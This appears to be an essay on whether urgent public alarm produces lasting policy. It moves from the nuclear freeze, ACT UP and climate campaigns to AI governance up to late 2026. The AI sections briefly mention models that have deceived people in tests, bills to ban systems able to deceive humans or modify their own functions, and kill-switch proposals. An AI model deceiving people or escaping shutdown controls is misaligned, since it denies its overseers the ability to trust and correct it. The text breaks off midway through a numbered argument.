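In 1980 the defence researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Supporters feared the two countries were drifting towards war. Ronald Reagan became president the next year, and his arms build-up and hostile speeches about the Soviet Union made many more people share that fear. *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement* describes how the campaign spread beyond its pacifist and environmental base during 1981.

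More than 500,000 people rallied for a nuclear weapons freeze in New York's Central Park in June 1982. That autumn, voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. According to History News Network, 275 city governments and 12 state legislatures also endorsed it, and public support was 70% or more. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in spring 1983, but the Republican Senate blocked it, and the freeze never became national policy (Waging Nonviolence's *Framing matters*, 2012). The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and Reagan then won 49 states.

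In March 1983 Reagan offered voters another answer to the same fear by announcing the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles that critics called "Star Wars". Boyer thinks the plan undercut the freeze campaign and that improving relations with Moscow later completed its decline. In the 1988–89 academic year, Boyer taught a course on nuclear weapons to students who barely remembered the movement. One had been to the Central Park rally with her mother and thought that 50,000 people had attended.

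Something similar had happened in the 1960s. Boyer argues that public fear of radioactive fallout was crucial in producing the 1963 treaty that moved nuclear tests underground. The treaty lasted, but within a few years people had largely stopped talking about nuclear war, even though the United States and the Soviet Union still had nuclear weapons and kept testing them. The treaty had dealt with the danger parents worried about most, which was radioactive material in their children's milk.

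Historians still argue about whether the freeze campaign influenced the arms treaties that followed. Peterson (2011), in *Peace through strength*, complains that historians of Reagan play the movement down, while its former members write much of its history. The best new evidence comes from declassified White House memos, which the historian Henry Maar used for a book reviewed in the Arms Control Association's *Freeze! The Grassroots Movement to Halt the Arms Race*. In the memos, national security adviser William Clark and others worried about the "accelerating growth of anti-nuclear sentiment".

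Protesters in Europe may have had a more direct effect. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which neither side would have medium-range missiles in Europe. That evening Richard Burt, a State Department official, told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea came from protesters' banners, according to a second History News Network article. The administration adopted it largely to weaken the protests. Six years later, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to a treaty that eliminated this whole class of missile.

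The movement very probably changed how Reagan's officials talked about nuclear weapons and made them more willing to negotiate. The case that it produced the treaties is weaker, because they also depended on Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons and on a Soviet leader who wanted the treaties and whose country was short of money.

About ten years after the nuclear freeze campaign peaked, the United States and Russia were cutting their arsenals, and Congress had suspended nuclear tests. The complete, verified freeze that the campaign had asked for never became a treaty. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew. The campaign had joined an older peace group in 1987, so some of its organisation survived after most of its supporters left.

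### ACT UP and AIDS drugs

In March 1987 the writer Larry Kramer told an audience in New York that many of them could be dead within five years. People who heard the speech founded ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power. They could see the danger for themselves because their friends were already dying. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved its first AIDS drug, AZT, that month.

ACT UP had specific demands for the FDA. It wanted the agency to approve drugs sooner and let patients have experimental drugs before trials were over, and it objected to trials that gave dying people a placebo. On 11 October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters near Washington. They had prepared by studying a handbook on how the agency worked. Steven Epstein's history *Impure Science* (1996) describes how activists with no scientific training learned enough virology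 and statistics for researchers to take their proposals seriously.

The FDA announced faster procedures for life-threatening diseases ten days after the protest. It was already working on them, partly because the Reagan administration liked deregulation. In Kingdon's terms, the politics stream was unusually favourable, and ACT UP had found a request that both dying patients and free-market conservatives could support.

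In 1989 Anthony Fauci, the government's leading AIDS scientist, endorsed a "parallel track" that would give drugs to people who could not join a trial. In 1991 the FDA approved a second drug, ddI, largely because it improved patients' immune-cell counts, without waiting for proof that it helped them live longer. The following year the agency made this approach a general rule called accelerated approval.

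Ten years later, accelerated approval was still in force, and the FDA was also using it for cancer drugs. Congress has since written it into law. The rule has the kind of defenders that Patashnik thinks a lasting reform needs, because drug companies want to sell their products sooner and patients with other diseases want the early access that people with AIDS demanded. American AIDS deaths fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997, after new combinations of drugs arrived. Companies and publicly funded scientists developed those drugs, but faster approval got them to patients earlier. The FDA approved one of them, indinavir, in 42 days.

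A lasting rule can still have bad effects. By 1994 some of the activists who had pushed for faster approval feared that patients were taking drugs without knowing whether they worked, and they asked the FDA to require a larger trial before approving a new drug. Other activists were furious. In 2021 the FDA used accelerated approval for Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, even though its outside advisers had found the evidence unconvincing. The manufacturer later withdrew the drug.

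ACT UP is the best example of a campaign that combined extreme urgency with careful policy work. Its members could adjust their requests as evidence came in, because drug trials reported results every year or two. Campaigners trying to prevent a disaster that has never happened get much less feedback.

### The climate mobilisation

The climate protests that spread from late 2018 asked for many things, but the easiest for governments to grant was a declaration of emergency. McHugh, Lemos and Morrison report in *Risk?* that 1,488 jurisdictions in 30 countries had made one by May 2020. By August 2022 the total was 2,252 in 39 countries, including 18 national governments.

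In Britain, Extinction Rebellion demanded a declaration of a climate emergency, net-zero emissions by 2025 and a citizens' assembly. It blocked roads and bridges in London for more than a week in April 2019, and on 1 May the House of Commons approved a motion declaring an emergency. The motion had no legal force, but in June Parliament changed the country's legal target for 2050 from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero.

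That change took only a few weeks because most of the work was already done. The Climate Change Act of 2008 let ministers strengthen the target with a short order. Ministers had also asked their official advisers about net zero in October 2018, before Extinction Rebellion held its first large protest. The protests may have made the decision easier or faster, but the government never accepted the group's 2025 deadline.

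Emergency declarations have not reliably predicted later decisions. Canada's House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 17 June 2019, and the next day the government approved the expansion of a major oil pipeline. When the campaign group Climate Emergency UK scored British councils on their climate work in 2023, the average was about 32%, although most councils had declared an emergency. The group set a demanding standard, and councils lack the money and powers for some of what it measured. The scores don't show whether declarations helped, because nobody knows how these councils would have done without them.

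A declaration is also easy to reverse, since almost nobody has a stake in keeping it. Durham County Council rescinded its declaration in July 2025, after Reform UK took control. The net-zero target is harder to remove because it is part of a law with an official advisory body and legally binding carbon budgets. But in October 2025 the Conservatives, whose government had adopted the target, promised to repeal the law.

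In the United States, the most important climate law of the period was the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which offered large tax credits for clean energy. In his 2021 interview, Patashnik discussed an early version of the bill and warned that reforms are in trouble when the opposing party stays angry and returns to power. No Republican voted for the Act. In July 2025 a Republican Congress ended or shortened its credits for wind, solar and electric cars, but left those for nuclear power largely in place. Companies had by then invested heavily in Republican districts, so giving businesses a stake in a law does not always protect it.

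All this happened within eight years, so a ten-year verdict will have to wait until the end of 2028 at the earliest.

### When emergency language opens politics and when it closes it

James Patterson and colleagues reviewed 119 publications to examine the wider effects of calling something an emergency (*The political effects of emergency frames in sustainability*, 2021). They found that emergency language can open up politics by attracting attention, giving new groups a voice and making governments decide faster, according to Utrecht University's summary, *Declaring sustainability issues as emergencies*. The school strikes had some of these effects and influenced local governments' decisions to declare emergencies (Newswise's *Climate emergencies*).

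Emergency language can also narrow political debate. Governments may cut short the slow search for a solution that different groups can accept, or restrict people's rights. They may also treat the symptoms and try to return to normal when the problem requires permanent change. Patterson and colleagues think these dangers are smaller in strong democracies than in highly polarised or authoritarian countries. They advise campaigners to use emergency language as one tool among several.

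McHugh and colleagues point out that politicians will respond differently to the same declaration. Some deny that there is an emergency, while others accept the risk but reject the label. Among those who accept the label, some see a threat to what they already have and others see an opportunity for reform. A campaigner who persuades a government to declare an emergency has not yet influenced which of these responses the government will choose.

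These reviews are better at listing what can happen than at showing how often it does, which leaves plenty of room for interpretation. Climate Emergency Declaration, a group that campaigns for declarations, cites Patterson's review in its *Study about the political effects of declaring a climate emergency* as evidence that the campaign has succeeded in key areas.

Parliament adopted Britain's net-zero target quickly and with almost no opposition, and the Commons debated it for only about 90 minutes. Members therefore had little chance to argue about who would pay for new heating or cars. Those arguments came later and helped to break the agreement between the parties.

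### Disruption is not the same as urgency

Evidence about disruptive tactics can't settle whether urgent messages work, because campaigns can use one without the other. Extinction Rebellion and ACT UP both paired urgent messages with blocked streets. The atomic scientists thought the world was in immediate danger, but they spent their time taking senators to dinner. A group can also block a road over an issue with no deadline.

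A *radical flank* is the part of a movement that uses more extreme tactics or makes more extreme demands than the rest. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about a moderate group working on animal rights or climate change, and about another group in the same movement. When the other group used tactics such as property destruction, people supported the moderate group more, because it seemed reasonable by comparison. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

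This result weakens the case that an extreme demand, such as an immediate worldwide halt, will automatically make a milder law look attractive. In these experiments, people reacted much more to what the radicals did than to what they wanted. But the participants were reading about invented groups and did not experience disruption such as blocked traffic themselves.

Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues tested the idea on a real campaign in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a group opposed to new oil and gas projects, disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional group. The share who supported Friends of the Earth rose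 by two to three percentage points, to just over half.

That is a small change. The survey had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard of the protests, so something else that drew attention to climate news that week could have affected both answers. More support for a charity is also a much smaller result than a new law.

The protests had legal consequences for the protesters. In 2022 and 2023 Parliament passed two laws that gave the police more power over disruptive demonstrations and created new offences. In July 2024 a court sent five people to prison for four or five years for planning the M25 action. The campaign's opponents can so far point to these laws as a lasting result, but it is harder to name one that the blockades produced. In 2024 a new Labour government promised to stop issuing new oil and gas licences, and Just Stop Oil claimed this as a victory when it ended its protests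 the next year. But Labour had its own reasons for the policy and had regularly criticised the group.

Extinction Rebellion had changed tactics by then. On New Year's Eve 2022 it announced that it would temporarily stop using public disruption as its main tactic and prioritise "relationships over roadblocks". In April 2023 it held a four-day legal gathering outside Parliament with around 200 other organisations. It had hoped for 100,000 people and estimated that about 60,000 came. The government ignored its demands.

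This is a rare case of a group changing its tactics while keeping its message as urgent as before. The gathering attracted allies who would not have joined a blockade, but it received much less news coverage than the 2019 protests. One event is weak evidence, particularly because the government in 2023 was less sympathetic to climate policy than the one in 2019.

### Comparing the campaigns

| Campaign and main request | Who had to agree | Who gained a stake in the result | What stood about ten years later |
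| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic scientists: civilian control | Congress and the president | Laboratories, universities and contractors | A civilian commission, with the military taking over finished weapons |
| Atomic scientists: international control | The United States and the Soviet Union | Nobody, because the plan failed | An arms race |
| Nuclear freeze: a halt to testing, production and deployment | The United States and the Soviet Union | Few people outside the movement | No freeze, but large cuts and a pause in American tests |
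| ACT UP: faster access to drugs | Mainly the FDA | Patients and drug companies | Accelerated approval, in wider use |
| Climate mobilisation: emergency declarations | Individual governments and councils | Almost nobody | After eight years, many declarations with uneven follow-through |

All the campaigners thought they were running out of time, so the strength of their alarm doesn't explain why some won more than others. The clearest lasting successes came when a single government or agency could grant the request and the campaigners understood that body's work in detail. International control and the freeze needed the consent of a rival power that American campaigners could barely influence. Climate declarations were easy to get but required very little of the governments that made them.

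This pattern may also reflect the size of the requests. Changing how one agency approves drugs is easier than ending an arms race, whatever tactics people use. A campaign can win more often by asking for less, but that won't help if the smaller request leaves the danger in place. The atomic scientists, for example, won civilian control but failed to prevent the arms race they feared.

Four campaigns are also too few to separate the effect of urgency from that of their other differences. These four are famous, while people tend to forget urgent campaigns that attracted no supporters or won a law that soon collapsed. A fair sample would include many more of these failures and would probably make urgent campaigning look less effective.

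It is even harder to know what would have happened without these campaigns. Some senators already disliked the May–Johnson bill, the FDA was already preparing faster procedures, and the British government had asked about net zero before the large protests began. Each campaign might have been decisive, or it might have sped up by a few months a change that was coming anyway. Historians of the freeze still disagree about which it was, even with the internal White House memos.

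## What bursts of alarm have produced in AI policy

In a 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause for six months, but no leading company did. Governments did respond to that year's warnings and to those of 2026, so we can check what they did and how much of it was still in place in December 2026.

The form of a response affects how long it lasts. A statement records what a politician or government thinks but obliges nobody to act. A voluntary step, such as letting outsiders test a model before release, changes what a company does, but the company can stop whenever it wants. A binding law imposes an enforceable duty. An executive order has some of the force of a law, but the next president can easily cancel it.

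### What 2023 left behind

In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. When the extinction statement came out a few days later, he wrote that his government was looking at it very carefully. In June he announced an international summit on AI safety.

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to cooperate and to meet again, but they didn't restrict anyone's AI development.

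At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks. By the Paris summit in February 2025, the mood had changed, and Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

The most durable result of 2023 is probably Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests companies' models for dangerous abilities. It grew out of a taskforce that ministers announced just before the pause letter, partly to help Britain build and use advanced AI models. The taskforce turned towards safety as the alarm grew. Labour kept the institute after winning the 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute. The Trump administration also kept the institute's American counterpart, though it removed "safety" from the name.

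President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further than the declaration. It used a Cold War law to make companies tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Europe's binding rules have lasted longer so far. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so in 2023 negotiators could add duties for the most capable general-purpose models to a draft law already in the legislative process. Those duties began to apply in August 2025.

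It is hard to tell how much of this the warnings caused. ChatGPT had already drawn governments' attention to AI before the open letters appeared, and the Associated Press reported that Biden grew more concerned after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. Still, the declaration's language about catastrophe would have been surprising a year earlier, and the warnings are the most obvious explanation for it.

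### SB 1047 and the laws that came after it

The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, then helped sponsor a California bill, SB 1047, through its lobbying arm. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It applied to models that took more than $100 million and more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors every year from 2026. The state could have sued a developer whose negligence led to mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

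Each side accused the other of scaremongering. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley, objected that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation. Some opponents told start-up founders that they could go to prison if someone misused their models. In fact, the criminal penalty was for developers who lied to the state about safety, and legislators removed it in August.

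The legislature passed the bill comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency, reporting of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, along these lines, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

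SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, much like those that companies promised in Seoul, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. But it doesn't require audits or the ability to shut a model down, and it omits SB 1047's liability for catastrophes.

New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls this the first such requirement in any state.

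SB 1047 may have prepared the way for these laws, or it may have delayed them. The argument for delay is that a more modest bill might have passed in 2024. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, most of it would have taken effect a year before SB 53. The fight over the bill also gave investors a reason to organise. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new political fund of more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI laws.

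The other reading is that people needed the fight over SB 1047 to find out what they could accept. The fight gave legislators and lobbyists experience, and Newsom's veto led directly to the expert report that gave him political cover the following year. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047 even after legislators adopted many of its suggestions, endorsed SB 53.

SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so Newsom's stated objection doesn't explain his change of mind. He more likely accepted the bill because it demanded less of companies and had his own experts' backing. It is therefore doubtful that he would have signed a similar bill in 2024, before those experts had reported.

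The timing also favours the second reading. Newsom signed SB 53 less than two months after GPT-5 disappointed its users, when White House advisers were declaring the warnings refuted. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* calls it the first major American AI safety bill to pass, and it passed while its supporters were on the defensive. Hochul signed the RAISE Act during the same period. The 2023 alarm may have started the process, but governors signed two of the three state laws when alarm was fairly low.

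The delay is easiest to measure for audits, which would have started in 2026 under SB 1047 and will start in 2028 in Illinois. Two years is an ordinary wait for a new regulation, but anyone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 may see those years as the only period in which audits could have helped.

### Ninety-nine votes to one

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's large tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. It threatened SB 53 and the RAISE Act before either had passed. Trump wanted to sign the bill by 4 July, so opponents had about seven weeks to get the clause removed.

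Opponents of the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws included Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, child-safety campaigners, musicians and AI safety groups. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state has a large music industry, briefly agreed to a five-year version with exceptions, then withdrew her support and proposed deleting the moratorium. In the early hours of 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it.

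The vote margin exaggerates how much senators disliked the moratorium. Ted Cruz, its chief supporter in the Senate, voted to delete it once he knew he had lost. The result had looked close until Blackburn changed her mind.

This short-window appeal worked, and it differed from Jurkovic's in useful ways. The deadline came from the legislative calendar, so people could believe it without accepting a forecast about superintelligence. Campaigners asked senators only to remove a clause. People could also support the request for unrelated reasons, such as children's safety, songwriters' rights or the powers of the states. But blocking a proposal in Congress is much easier than passing one, so the vote is weak evidence about whether the same coalition could win a pause.

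The victory was also incomplete, because Congress could still revive the moratorium it had deleted. Republican leaders tried to do so in the annual defence bill later that year. When that failed, Trump signed an order in December directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

In June 2026, less than a year after 99 senators voted to delete a clause that would have preempted (overridden) state AI laws, the idea returned to Congress in a milder, bipartisan form. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft offered some federal safety rules in exchange for preemption, but one safety group thought they did too little.

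### The June order

Trump issued an executive order in June 2026 that called for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order came before the summer's break-ins became public and three months before Coxon resigned, so neither could have prompted it.

According to its text, the order was not intended to create a licence. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that it created one in practice, because the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor may not see access as optional.

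The federal government was now examining new models before their public release, as many advocates had wanted since 2023, but the arrangement depended on one administration's willingness to continue it. In September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley said he was glad that officials were already doing some testing informally, and wanted "a little more process around it" so that it would continue (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

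### Congress after Coxon

Lichtenberg reports that within about 48 hours of Coxon's resignation on 8 September, Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP had proposed banning "out-of-control" development. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government was following the situation closely and that solutions existed (CP24, *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears*, 2026).

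Legislation was less certain. By 15 September Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was working on an AI bill but was unsure whether the parties could agree on one. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, thought talk of AI wiping out humanity was overstated. He said companies could slow down voluntarily, but the United States would lose its lead over China if it imposed a moratorium. Senate Republicans held their weekly policy lunch that day, and several told Roll Call they had not discussed AI regulation in depth.

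There were already plenty of proposals:

| Sponsors | What the bill would do | Position in September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obernolte and Trahan | Make large developers publish safety frameworks, and override state laws on AI development for three years | Introduced, with opposition from some safety advocates and Democrats |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control | Introduced, without enough support |
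| Lieu and Moran | Require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | Introduced, without enough support |
| Kennedy | Require a kill switch that companies control | Kennedy planned to ask the Senate to pass it without a vote |
| Thune and Klobuchar | Build on their earlier bill on AI innovation and accountability | Text not yet public |
| Sanders and Casar | Ban superintelligence, and pause advanced AI until a new department writes safety rules | Announced earlier in the month and unveiled on 23 September, but not yet numbered |

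Kingdon's "solutions looking for issues" were therefore available when the problem arrived, but Congress lacked time and had not agreed on which to choose. Eight days after the resignation, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window to pass anything before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican behind one of the kill-switch bills, thought a broader AI law was impossible before the elections and probably for the rest of the year.

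By the end of the month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a weak one about AI's effect on electricity bills. Concern about bills, one of the public's more ordinary complaints about AI, had come closer to producing legislation than concern about extinction.

The Sanders–Casar bill comes closest to what the most urgent advocates want. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) says it would permanently prohibit any AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Some offences could bring up to 20 years in prison. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill by name, and one of them called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

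The bill also shows how hard it is to define what should be banned. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would ban systems with "precursor characteristics" of superintelligence, including the capacity to deceive humans or modify their own functions. Greg Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but models already on sale have deceived people in tests, so a strict regulator might find that the ban covered them too. A new department would have to settle this, presumably while companies challenged it in court.

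Even some sympathetic groups had reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, so its main use for now is to set out a position before the 2028 presidential election. Sanders had been working on legislation to pause AI before Coxon resigned, though Coxon gave the bill a larger audience.

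The quickest binding result came from California, where Newsom signed an order on 18 September, ten days after the resignation, to speed up a state law that provides for independent oversight of AI companies. He could act within days because the legislature had already passed the law. Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill that required independent audits. He was now considering a presidential campaign, as was Wes Moore of Maryland, who published a plan to regulate AI four days after Newsom's order.

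By 30 November, the states had so far led AI regulation and pressure for new federal restrictions was building, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Control of Congress was about to change after the Democrats' success in the midterms. If a federal law passes in 2027, the alarm of September 2026 may deserve some of the credit, but its effect will be difficult to separate from that of the election.

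### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

President Trump's first reaction was hostile. On 14 September he called the fear of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. At the United Nations eight days later, he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and told delegates that whoever won superintelligence would win.

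Trump agreed with the advocates that superintelligence would be decisive but drew the opposite conclusion about what to do.

Trump's tone did soften, but only to a limited extent. Reuters reported in early November, in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they left the United States well placed against China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

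The administration also took some modest steps. During President Xi Jinping's visit in late September, it set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged companies to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei praised the hotline and noted the accord. Neither is a law, but a working hotline could be valuable in an emergency, and the two governments might keep it because it requires very little of them.

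Less helpfully, the White House changed the vocabulary. Trump had complained that the word "artificial" made AI sound fake, and his executive order of 29 September uses "Super Intelligence" instead, defining it as whatever "artificial intelligence" already covered. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, points out that the term can no longer mark a line at which more capable systems would need closer checks. The order doesn't bind Congress, and the Sanders–Casar bill has its own definition, but campaigners who have spent years explaining why superintelligence is different from a chatbot must now do so while the president uses one term for both.

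Trump's tone changed during a period that included a summit with China, an election his party lost and months of news about AI agents breaking into companies, so Coxon should not get all the credit for this. Trump could also quickly change his tone again.

### What Anthropic's delay buys

Companies can act faster than legislatures. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model.) He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

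The AI Futures Project put the six-week delay into its forecasting model. Lifland reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is so small because Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep finding better methods in the meantime, and the next model will benefit from them when training starts.

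Anthropic's other experiment may do more, although it sounds smaller. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. This interrupts the loop in which each model helps to build the next. Amodei suggested that a law should require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives median estimates for both:

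| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures are uncertain and rather generous. The first row assumes Anthropic keeps to the wait for as long as AI is rapidly improving AI, which it has not promised to do. The second assumes the law applies from January 2027 and covers every small improvement. No such law exists, and Congress could hardly pass one by then.

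Judging the training delay by how long it postpones dangerous AI is also a little unfair, because Amodei's stated aim was to have better security in place before the new model existed. If thieves would otherwise have stolen the weights, or if the extra alignment work succeeds, the six weeks could matter far more than the forecast two or three days' delay to dangerous AI suggests. Outsiders, except perhaps the embedded evaluators, will find that hard to check.

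Some LessWrong readers wondered whether the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have finished training one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham after such a public announcement. A third noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That would be a bigger sacrifice than a schedule change and harder to undo in January.

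Whether outside alarm caused any of this is uncertain. Amodei signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July, before Coxon resigned, and published the first of his two essays on pacing in September, after the resignation. Employees who publicly endorsed Coxon's warning may have influenced him more than the 100 million views did, since Anthropic needs to keep those employees. Amodei credits a similar mechanism for earlier improvements across the industry. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

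A voluntary delay by one company leaves its competitors free to catch up, which is why Amodei also wants legislation. He thinks a federal bill should mainly set a minimum and let states go further in most areas, which conflicts with the Obernolte–Trahan bill's three-year override of state laws. After three years of warnings, the debate in Washington is still partly about whether to keep the laws that states have passed.

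### An urgent message and a patient method

While public attention rose and fell, ControlAI was asking politicians for meetings. The group thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction and wants governments to prohibit it. Its message is about as alarming as any in the field, but its method is ordinary. It briefs politicians one at a time and then asks them to sign something.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that ControlAI's British campaign started in December 2024 with no contacts and about three full-time advisers. In 16 months, the campaign persuaded 125 politicians from several parties to support a statement that recognises the extinction risk from AI and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. It also led to two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment to a government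 bill in March 2026.

The assessment calls this one of the fastest and most efficient advocacy campaigns its researchers could find in recent British politics, and recommends giving ControlAI more money. But signatures and debates are still far from becoming law. An MP can sign a statement in a minute and never vote on the subject, just as a council can declare a climate emergency and carry on as before.

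ControlAI took the same approach elsewhere. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States, according to ControlAI (2026). In Canada almost all the work fell to Samuel Buteau, who had been a senior safety scientist in Yoshua Bengio's research group. He gives his results under the name Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*

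Since his first meeting in July 2025, Buteau has personally briefed more than 135 Canadian lawmakers for at least half an hour each, which he puts at nearly a third of Parliament. He has given more than 200 briefings, so he has evidently briefed many of them more than once. ControlAI says he briefed 34 lawmakers in February 2026.

Buteau hoped to start what he calls a preference cascade, in which many people privately hold a view but keep quiet because they think they are alone, and each one who speaks makes it easier for the next. A half-hour meeting lets a politician ask naive questions without an audience. A public list then shows the others that they are not alone.

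The list opened in June 2026, almost a year after the first meeting, and now has the support of more than 40 parliamentarians, who want Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" agreement prohibiting superintelligence. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists members of several parties, as well as senators. One MP signed on behalf of all the roughly twenty Bloc Québécois MPs. If the total counts each of them, a large part of it reflects a single party's decision. That decision may matter more in a vote than twenty separate signatures would, but it is weaker evidence of how many people the briefings persuaded.

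The campaign also used Parliament's normal procedures. ControlAI's staff appeared before two Senate committees and two House committees, and three of the four accepted its written submissions as evidence. In testimony published by the House of Commons of Canada, one of the group's representatives urged the committee to stop anyone from developing superintelligence on Canadian soil, and one of its founders later spoke within the usual five minutes. The message was clearly urgent, but members didn't have to drop everything to respond. They could ask questions, call other witnesses and return to the subject the next month.

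These figures come mostly from ControlAI itself, and they measure effort and expressed support. *The remarkable story of AIGS Canada*, a post about another Canadian nonprofit, reports that a growing number of parliamentarians and officials have heard the case and are sincerely concerned, but concludes that superintelligence "has yet to become a political priority in Ottawa". AIGS Canada has its own work to promote, but the fact that Canada has no law against superintelligence supports this conclusion.

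Buteau's results are evidence against the belief that politicians will listen to warnings about extinction only if campaigners soften them. But reaching a third of one parliament took one person 16 months of full-time work. The country has no leading AI company, and the treaty its lawmakers are asking for would need the agreement of the United States and China.

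## How much to stake on a short window

If the chance to prevent a catastrophe will be gone in 6 to 12 months, campaigners can't rely on briefing a parliament one member at a time, and much other work in AI governance will finish too late to help. Jurkovic's case for most nontechnical people in AI safety to change what they do has four steps:

1. METR's findings at Anthropic are strong evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away.
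2. Unless the leading company makes such a system safe in time, averting catastrophe may well require a pause or pacing within 6 to 12 months.
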